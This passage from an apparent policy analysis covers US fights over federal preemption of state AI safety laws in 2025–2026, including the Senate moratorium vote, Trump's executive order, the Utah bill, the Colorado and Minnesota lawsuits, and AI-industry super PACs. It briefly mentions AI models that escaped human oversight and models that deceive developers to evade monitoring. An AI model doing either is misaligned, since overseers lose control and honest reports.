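The Senate voted 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

By then, at four in the morning, the moratorium had already failed. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise minutes earlier. He said that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested that the Senate adopt by voice vote Blackburn's amendment to delete the whole section, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. Cruz then voted with her, against his own proposal, and any senator who still supported the moratorium had nothing to gain by defending it alone.

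Cruz said that the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that Trump had called it a "terrific agreement". Cruz had an obvious reason to say so, but the outcome probably did depend on a handful of Republicans. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had voted to strike the moratorium, they would have needed four Republicans to win. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, who joined the effort to strike it, would have made two.

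Alvarez blames the moratorium's failure on poor drafting and the rules of reconciliation. She agrees that near-unanimous Senate opposition to blocking state laws was not the cause. Her account is more credible because she opposed the moratorium and would have liked to cite the vote as evidence of a consensus. It also explains why the moratorium's supporters soon tried again.

### The defense bill

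The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed withholding some broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws. In September, Cruz published a legislative framework on AI and promised to bring the moratorium back.

On November 17 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so members often add measures that could not pass on their own. Trump endorsed the plan the next day in a post that warned China would catch up with the United States and asked Congress to use the defense bill "or pass a separate Bill" (quoted in Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

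Republicans could not use reconciliation this time, so they needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside their party. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the provision "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, saw no connection between the provision and defense. He took the new attempt as a sign of how much the technology industry wanted preemption, and cited reports that companies were spending even more on lobbying. He noted that John Thune and Mike Johnson, who led the Republicans in the Senate and House, had not argued publicly for it. Congress left the ban out of the final bill.

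### The executive order of December 2025

The administration had prepared an alternative. Reporters had already seen a draft executive order in November, and Trump signed the final version on December 11. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave federal officials these main tasks:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
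- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- The Commerce Department had to make states on that list ineligible for certain broadband money, though only for funds that do not pay for building networks.
- Other agencies had to consider whether to withhold grants from such states, or to require them not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money.
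- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

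One of those two advisers was David Sacks, the technology venture capitalist who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The order also required officials to consult him on the lawsuits, the list of state laws and the work of both commissions, which gave him a formal part in almost every step.

Trump did limit the proposed law, which was not to preempt state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions resemble the objections that had defeated the moratorium, especially those about children. But they applied only to the proposed law, so officials could still oppose a child safety bill by other means.

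The order did not stop New York, where Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

### The state laws that the sponsors named

Whether safety bills provoked this campaign depends partly on which state laws its sponsors had in mind, and in 2025 they mostly complained about subjects other than safety.

| Statement | State laws or people named | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte at a House hearing, May 2025 | State privacy frameworks | States obstruct federal law |
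| Cruz on the Senate floor, June 30, 2025 | No law, but Newsom, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass and New York politician Zohran Mamdani | Democratic states want to "mandate woke AI" |
| Trump's post, November 18, 2025 | None | A patchwork, "Woke AI" and competition with China |
| Executive order, December 11, 2025 | Colorado's AI Act | A patchwork, ideological bias and regulation beyond state borders |

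None of the last three statements mentions SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The only state law any of them names is Colorado's, which concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The omission of the safety bills is weak evidence that the politicians did not care about them, because politicians choose public reasons that appeal to their supporters, and "woke AI" is an easier target for a Republican than a company's safety report.

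The order's details suggest that it was written with such laws in mind. The Commerce Department's list had to identify laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A national disclosure standard "for AI models" would also directly replace the reports that SB 53 requires, though it would be an odd remedy for a law about hiring software. Newsom had signed SB 53 ten weeks before the order.

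### Pressure on Utah

In February 2026, the White House opposed a specific safety bill, Utah's HB 286. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced the bill, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set civil penalties. PYMNTS, a business news site, compared it to New York's RAISE Act. Fiefia told a committee that the bill would not interfere with development or "micromanage algorithms", and the committee supported it unanimously.

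The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but does not say what is wrong with it. The White House sent it to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader in Utah's Senate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when a reporter asked, according to KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station.

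The memo had no legal force, but it stopped the bill. Mike Schultz, the speaker of Utah's House, said he understood the federal government's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*. He promised that a separate bill on companion chatbots would go ahead. That the White House tolerated a bill about a consumer product but stopped one about frontier developers is the clearest evidence that the administration objected to safety legislation itself, even a mild disclosure law.

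It also shows that federal pressure worked best on leaders who had more to lose from a quarrel with Trump, as Republicans in Utah did compared with Hochul. But other Republicans resented the intervention. On March 3 more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. They reminded him of the order's exception for child safety, which covered part of Fiefia's bill.

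### The lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, more than four months after the order, when it asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act. xAI had sued on April 9 to block the act before it took effect on June 30.

The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law. The act made companies guard against unintentional differences in how their systems treat racial groups or the sexes, but exempted programs meant to increase diversity. The department said this combination required companies to discriminate. xAI also argued that the act violated its freedom of speech.

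The Equal Protection argument and the complaint about "woke" outputs would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate discrimination. Trump's order had suggested other grounds that could apply to any state AI law, including the burden on interstate commerce, but the department did not test the commerce argument in its first case.

Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might soon replace the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On April 27 a magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the act. Colorado enacted a much narrower law on May 14, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new law removed many of the disputed provisions and might leave xAI with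 nothing to sue over.

The Federal Trade Commission was due to issue a statement on deceptive practices in March, but it published only a proposal, in July. By then Colorado had already repealed the law that was the proposal's main example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

xAI had less success against Minnesota, which banned AI tools that "nudify" people by turning ordinary photographs into realistic naked images. The company sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department again supported it, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company appealed the same day. The ruling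 did not settle whether the ban violates free speech, so it tells other states little about whether their laws are safe.

### The March framework and the June draft

Trump's order had also called for a proposal for a federal law, and in March 2026 the White House issued a National AI Legislative Framework. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, treats the framework, the order and the Colorado case as parts of the same policy toward the states.

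In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at carrying out cyberattacks than any before it. The announcement made it harder to argue that the government should do nothing about advanced models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" that followed among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws.

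On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it included safety rules, which helps explain why Trahan was now willing to accept preemption. Its three-year block on state rules could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) singled out California's law. The safety laws, which sponsors had hardly mentioned in 2025, were now central to the deal.

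The draft borrowed much from those laws but differed in its coverage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the texts:

- The draft covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue. California and New York place at least light duties on smaller frontier developers.
- Deaths and damage did not have to come from a single incident to count as a catastrophe, so the federal definition was broader.
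- Companies would have had to report some safety incidents that caused no harm, another point on which the draft was stricter.
- The draft did not count it as an incident if a model deceived its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The state laws do.

The last difference matters most to people who worry about losing control of AI. A model's deception of its developer may be the only warning before a disaster, and the draft would have allowed a company not to disclose it.

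Industry, civil society and labor groups criticized the draft, according to the Washington Examiner. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, addressed some of these complaints but still preempted state laws. According to a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that works on AI auditing, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If state laws lapsed as soon as the president signed the bill, and federal officials then took a year to write the new rules, developers would have no specific safety duties for that year.

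Congress moved slowly on AI legislation. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The change in autumn 2026

Several incidents over the summer, including cases in which AI models escaped human oversight, strengthened the opponents of preemption. On September 16 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signatories included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had both sponsored SB 1047, as well as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Safety advocates had gained allies who had little to do with SB 1047, much as the moratorium's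 opponents had in 2025.

AI company leaders also changed what they asked for in public. In early 2025 large companies had asked the White House for relief from state laws. In September 2026 leaders of the largest laboratories called for slower development. By early December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had published a call for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Brockman was also one of the main funders of the super PAC network Leading the Future. His two positions can be consistent, because a person can want strict national standards and still oppose state laws. But it had become much harder for OpenAI to argue publicly that developers should be left alone.

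The administration's position had shifted even further. In February it had called Utah's disclosure bill unfixable, but by December it was demanding considerably more than that bill would have required. A White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, also describe the administration as already, in effect, requiring approval before companies release advanced models.

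Their article, published on December 4, compares the three main frontier AI bills then before Congress. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Representative Don Beyer, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat |
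| Republican support | One member, Celeste Maloy of Utah | None | None |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main federal requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Companies need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

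Trahan had accepted preemption in the summer, but her revised bill left it out, and Obernolte had not signed on. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

His absence suggests why preemption may return. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but an AI safety bill would still need Trump's signature and 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need Republican support. Many Republicans have wanted a single national rule since 2025, and Trahan was still negotiating with Obernolte in December. The three bills are therefore better evidence of what Democrats now ask for than of what Congress will pass.

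## Super PACs as a threat to legislators

Less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. They copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which had frightened many politicians in 2024 by attacking a few of them. That strategy works best on an issue most voters ignore, and by 2026 voters were paying more attention to AI than they ever had to crypto.

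### What the law allows

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two court rulings in 2010 made this possible. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court let corporations spend unlimited amounts on elections. A federal appeals court then struck down the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently of candidates, according to Ballotpedia's *SpeechNOW.org v. Federal Election Commission*. Until then, such a group could accept no more than $5,000 a year from one person, according to PBS's *New Political Groups Face Zero Spending and Donation Limits*. Marc Andreessen later gave the super PAC Leading the Future $12.5 million in a single day.

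Independent spending means advertisements, mailings and text messages that a group plans and pays for by itself. Super PACs and corporations may not give money to candidates' campaigns. Companies with federal contracts may not contribute to elections at all, according to *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024), a report by Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence. Contractors can easily get around this ban. Perplexity, an AI company and government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate company, Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

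Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code do not. In theory these nonprofits exist to promote causes, but they can also buy political advertising and give money to super PACs. The super PAC then lists the nonprofit as its donor, and the public cannot trace the money any further. Groups that disclose no donors spent more than $276 million on television advertising in federal races in 2023 and 2024, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections*, a figure that excludes streaming and social media.

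### How a threat works without an attack

Industries give politicians surprisingly little, considering what they stand to gain. Federal sugar policy was worth more than $1 billion to producers in 1998, but the industry's political committees gave only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle (Chamon and Kaplan, *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, 2013). Many studies have also failed to find that contributions change how legislators vote, and some scholars conclude that the money has little effect.

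Chamon and Kaplan argue instead that much of an industry's influence comes from money it never spends. Suppose a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate in a race and tells her it would give her opponent $10,000 if she refused to support its policy. Her decision is worth $12,000 to her, but the public record shows only $2,000.

"The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions" found that in House elections from 1984 to 1990, nonpartisan interest groups often gave to both parties but very rarely to both candidates in the same race. The paper's model predicts this, because a group that can threaten one candidate has no need to pay both. The evidence is indirect, since groups don't have to disclose threats, and it comes from a time when the law capped each group's contributions. In the model, lower caps weaken interest groups, which suggests that a super PAC, which has no cap, can make a much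 larger threat.

In an example with invented numbers, a legislator values keeping her seat at 100 points and believes that supporting an AI safety bill carries a 10 percent chance of an attack by an industry group. An attack would lose her 6 percent of the vote, which would reduce her chance of reelection by 30 percentage points. Her expected loss from supporting the bill is therefore 0.10 × 0.30 × 100, or 3 points. The bill is worth 5 points to her, because she believes in it and some voters will give her credit, so she supports it. Then the group defeats one of her colleagues, and she raises her estimate of the risk to 20 percent. Her expected loss is now 6 points, and she drops the bill, even though the group has spent nothing against her.

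Suppose there are 100 such legislators, and the values they place on the bill are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points. Each attack costs $10 million, and the group attacks enough of the bill's remaining supporters to keep its threat believable.

| Chance of an attack | Expected cost of supporting the bill | Legislators who drop it | Legislators who still support it | Attacks the group must pay for |
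|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 points | 30 | 70 | 7 ($70 million) |
| 20 percent | 6 points | 60 | 40 | 8 ($80 million) |
| 30 percent | 9 points | 90 | 10 | 3 ($30 million) |

The most frightening threat is the cheapest because it leaves so few legislators to attack. But that low cost depends on legislators expecting one another to give in. If all 100 supported the bill anyway, carrying out a threat to attack 30 percent of supporters would require 30 attacks and cost the group $300 million.

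The threat also works only if legislators believe the group will carry it out. Once a legislator has refused, punishing her costs money and may not change the bill's fate, so a group may have to spend heavily on one race to earn a reputation for following through. The threat works better on issues few voters care about, because on other issues supporting the bill wins votes. It is weaker if the advertisements also bring their target fame and donations. If an attack therefore lowers her chance of reelection by only 5 percentage points, a 20 percent risk of attack lowers it by only 1 point.

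### Fairshake's 2024 campaign

Few voters cared about crypto. Only about 7 percent of Americans held or used it in 2023, according to a Federal Reserve survey that Public Citizen cites. But by mid-2024 the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had raised $202.9 million, mostly from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $44 million. Fairshake had one affiliate for Republican races, Defend American Jobs, and one for Democratic races, Protect Progress. Together the three committees spent $133 million on independent campaigning in the 2024 cycle, according to the Federal Election Commission's *PAC Table 3a* (2025).

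A person familiar with the strategy told the *New Yorker* that Fairshake would help politicians who favored crypto and attack its opponents without mercy, in remarks that Transformer reprinted. Fairshake's best-known targets were three Democrats:

- Katie Porter, a member of the House, was running for the Senate in California. Fairshake spent $10 million against her in the primary.
- Jamaal Bowman, a member of the House from New York, faced $2 million in advertising in his primary.
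- Sherrod Brown of Ohio chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Crypto interests spent more than $40 million to replace him with Bernie Moreno, a Republican businessman, according to AP's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* (2025).

All three lost. The advertisements did not mention crypto. One against Bowman opened with the question "What happened to decency?", according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto giants amass political capital after backing winning primary candidates* (2024). Leaving crypto out made sense if the goal was to deter other politicians, who already knew who was paying and why. The advertisements only had to give voters a reason to dislike the candidate.

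Public Citizen thinks the threat also worked on people Fairshake never attacked. Fairshake announced that it would spend money on Montana's Senate race without saying on which side. Senator Jon Tester, a Democrat who had been skeptical of crypto, then voted for a bill the industry wanted, and by August Fairshake had announced no further plans for the state. The sequence suggests that the threat influenced Tester, but he was also running for reelection in a state Trump had won in 2020, which gave him other reasons to move away from his party.

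Counts of Fairshake's victories vary with the date and the races included, but all are high. Jones, in *Majority Win*, put the success rate for the whole cycle above 90 percent. That rate is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Fairshake mostly backed candidates in the primaries of safe districts, according to Cryptonewz (2024), and many of them were going to win anyway. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the crypto industry's political spending, suspects that Fairshake also avoided races it was likely to lose. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, notes that it largely stayed out of the Massachusetts Senate race, where a pro-crypto Republican challenged Elizabeth Warren and lost by nearly 20 points.

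Even the famous defeats had other causes. Bowman's criticism of Israel drew pro-Israel groups into his race, and they received far more attention than Fairshake. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found that AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby, and its affiliates had spent $32 million in 29 races where Fairshake also spent money. Some crypto insiders privately wondered whether Fairshake had followed AIPAC into races to look powerful. Brown lost by about 3.5 percentage points in a Republican-leaning state with Trump on the ballot.

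Whether Fairshake beat Brown matters less for deterrence, though, than whether politicians think it did. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, encouraged that belief, writing after the election that opposing crypto was "a good way to end your career". Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026, this time calling crypto "a part of America's economy". Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that Chris Pappas, a Democrat running for the Senate in New Hampshire, went from an F to an A in a Coinbase-backed group's ratings within eight months. Fairshake had $165 million at the time and had not announced which races it would enter. Fear of that money may explain both changes, but Trump's enthusiasm for crypto and the industry's success in Congress had also made opposition look less useful.

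The super PACs' threat to legislators has limits. Crypto groups spent $10.4 million in Illinois in 2026 to keep Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate, but she won it (Duong 2026, *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*). Threatening both parties also angers people in both. Republicans complained in 2024 that Fairshake was helping Democrats in Arizona and Michigan, and the Democratic donor Ron Conway broke with it over its spending in Ohio. He told its other backers that he had been working too long with people who did not share his values, though a year later he gave $500,000 to the AI industry's equivalent of Fairshake.

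### Leading the Future

Leading the Future was announced on August 25, 2025. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Conway, Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a founder of the data company Palantir. Its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, and Zac Moffatt. Vlasto had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Moffatt ran a Republican consulting firm and had been Mitt Romney's digital director, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*.

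The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and the politicians who support such policies. Vlasto and Moffatt described their opponents as "a vast force" trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, and called their own side "the counterforce". They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York was then deciding on the RAISE Act, and California on SB 53.

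Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI. Public First, the rival network, accuses it of privately fighting all regulation. The accusation has some support, because Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both backed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which came with no federal safety rules. But they could have backed it and still preferred a moratorium that included such rules.

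Like Fairshake, Leading the Future has a main committee that funds one affiliate for Democratic races, Think Big, and another for Republican races, American Mission. The main committee gave each affiliate $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and another $10 million in the second, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Separate committees are useful because both networks concentrate on primaries, usually in the party likely to win the seat. A committee with a Democratic identity can campaign among Democrats while making the network's Republican spending less noticeable. In October 2026, Leading the Future added a fourth committee, Building the Future, for candidates who favor data centers.

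It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not name its donors. The nonprofit is meant to advertise for the industry's policies, above all regulation by the federal government instead of the states, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

The super PACs' own donors are public, and there are very few of them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, White's tracker of federal election filings, lists these large gifts:

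| Donors | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | August 22, 2025 | $12.5 million each |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | September 12, 2025 | $12.5 million each |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | February 11, 2026 | $12.5 million each |

These four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised. By April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million. The difference may be pledges or money for Build American AI. A group that hopes to deter legislators benefits from announcing a large number, whether or not it has the cash.

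The network spent far less than Fairshake had. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million across 50 federal races, which is less than crypto interests spent in Ohio alone in 2024. Most of the money supported candidates, but the network spent $8.2 million on attacks, all against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who lost his congressional primary in June 2026.

Spending so much on one candidate is a poor way to change the next Congress. According to KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), White told NPR that a single junior member would have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs were mainly "sending a message to other candidates". The network spent nothing against any Republican in a federal race, so a Republican who favored AI safety laws had more to fear from the White House, as Utah's legislators had found, than from Leading the Future.

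### OpenAI and its president

OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms and that the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity", according to Transformer. The filings support this account, since they list the couple and not the company. Duong attributes the $25 million given to Leading the Future to OpenAI in one place and to the Brockmans in another.

An OpenAI executive responsible for public policy helped prepare for the network's launch, even if the company contributed no money. Transformer, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations in 2025 about the need to shape policy in the industry's favor. Lehane had previously been behind much of Coinbase's political work. The Washington Times' *Leading the Future* reports that he also held talks with Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs,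 before the launch.

The distinction probably matters less to legislators than to lawyers. A state senator considering a bill that OpenAI dislikes knows that the company's president has helped pay for attacks on the sponsor of a similar bill.

### Meta's money in the states

Meta built its own state political operation. According to KERA News, it funds super PACs that try to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and it joined Google in backing another focused on California's legislative races. Meta promised the first of this money in 2025, while SB 53 was pending, though Meta's aims went beyond that bill.

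Meta's approach puts more direct pressure on legislators who write state bills. The federal committees in Leading the Future could punish Bores only because he ran for Congress. A state legislator with no plans to run for Congress has little to fear from them, but has to worry about a group that spends on state legislative races. Those races also tend to be much cheaper than congressional ones, so the same sum can threaten more people.

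### Public First and Anthropic's $20 million

The industry's network launched before Public First, which Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, two former members of Congress, founded in response, according to doc.surf's *Leading the Future*. The donors' behavior fits that account. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift in February 2026, almost six months after Leading the Future's launch, and complained of the "vast resources" flowing to opponents of AI regulation. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" had particularly motivated him.

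Public First has the same party structure as the networks it opposes:

| | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main committee | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
| For Democratic races | Protect Progress | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| For Republican races | Defend American Jobs | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Affiliated nonprofit | None formally | Build American AI | Public First Action |
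| Largest known donors | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Spending on federal races | $133 million in the 2024 cycle | $37.3 million in the 2026 cycle | $16.6 million by summer 2026 |

Anthropic gave its money to the nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. The nonprofit still gave at least $5.5 million to the network's super PACs. Transformer concluded that this money must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. The publication, which often criticizes the industry's lobbying, found this hard to reconcile with the group's campaign to make AI companies more transparent. It pointed out that Leading the Future had named every donor to its super PACs and had not passed money to them through a nonprofit.

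Cohen replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in American politics, but that is a weak defense for a group whose website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The named donors included two Anthropic researchers, one of them Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, and several people with ties to effective altruism. Voters might reasonably want to know whether the anonymous donors had similar connections.

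Public First's super PACs are not strictly Anthropic's, as news reports often describe them, given the condition on Anthropic's gift. But the condition makes less difference than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy advertising, other donors' money becomes available for elections.

Public First weakens the industry's threat even when its candidates lose. In the invented example, an attack cut a legislator's chance of reelection by 30 percentage points. If friendly advertising undid half that damage, a 20 percent risk of attack would lower her chances by 3 points instead of 6, and she would go back to supporting a bill she valued at 5 points. A second network can also threaten candidates who side with the industry. Crypto's critics had no comparable fund in 2024.

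Voters also have stronger feelings about AI than they had about crypto. Many worry about AI's effects on jobs and energy bills, according to KERA News, so a candidate may win votes by promising to regulate it and telling voters who paid for the ads against her. Katie Harbath, a consultant who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, called the spending "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races the way the companies wanted.

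## The Bores race and the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future carried out its threat against only one legislator. It spent about $8.2 million to keep Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, out of Congress, and he narrowly lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. But the winner had sponsored the same act, and groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. In November, candidates backed by AI money did well in safe seats but badly in competitive ones. No clear case is on record of a legislator giving up a safety bill for fear of the super PACs, though such fear would be hard to detect.

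### The first target

Bores, a computer engineer who once worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025. Jerry Nadler, the longtime incumbent, was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the primary would almost certainly decide the election. In November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Bores said in a statement to Newsday (2026) that AI donors had pledged $10 million to stop him.

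By the time of the primary, the network supported the final RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened, but it kept attacking Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Since New York's law was already settled, the attacks make more sense as a warning to legislators in other states who might write a bill like his first one.

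An early Leading the Future advertisement against Bores said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future thus told voters that the fight was about AI regulation, whereas Fairshake had kept crypto out of its advertisements. Several of Leading the Future's donors were also major donors to Trump, and Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, thought the district an odd choice for such a group because it is so liberal.

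Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. He warned that they would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and argued that voting for his opponents meant voting to leave the industry alone. A week before the primary he published an article headlined "Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign", listed in The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026).

That message became harder to sustain once the other side's money arrived. Public First's Democratic committee began with $450,000 in February, when the industry's committee had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate, told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funded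 were spending millions to elect Bores. Bores replied that the race was between two ideologies rather than two companies.

### What the polls can show

According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. The claim is plausible but hard to check. A poll from early February 2026 put Bores at 9 percent, but the network had declared him a target about three months earlier.

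Two polling firms each surveyed the district in late winter and again in May. Comparing each firm's two polls is fairer than comparing polls from different firms.

| | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, February 25 to March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| GQR, May 12 to 14 | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Hart Research, March 9 to 13 | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Hart Research, May 6 to 9 | 21% | 20% | 17% |
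| Result, June 23 | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% |

Bores gained 15 points in one pair of polls and 2 in the other. Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, gained 12 and 6 points in the same polls, although no AI group spent heavily for or against him. Both men rose as Schlossberg lost support and undecided voters chose a candidate. The attacks probably helped make Bores better known in a crowded field, as NPR concluded in a report carried by Michigan Public. But because Lasher rose about as much without a backlash, most of Bores's rise can be explained without one.

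### How much each side spent

News reports put the AI money in the race at anywhere from $15 million to more than $29 million. Much of the difference comes from timing. In early June, federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.17 million against Bores and $5.50 million for him. The supporting money came from three groups:

- Jobs and Democracy, Public First's committee for Democratic races, had spent $3.01 million.
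- You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds, had spent $1.90 million.
- Dream NYC had spent about $580,000.

In the last three weeks before the primary, spending against Bores roughly doubled and spending for him more than tripled. Jobs and Democracy spent $294,142 on a single digital advertising purchase on June 15, according to Citation Needed. Another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $5 million when it bought its first advertisements for Bores five days before the primary (Wimbish 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*).

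The later totals still disagree, mainly because they count different groups.

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Whose support it includes |
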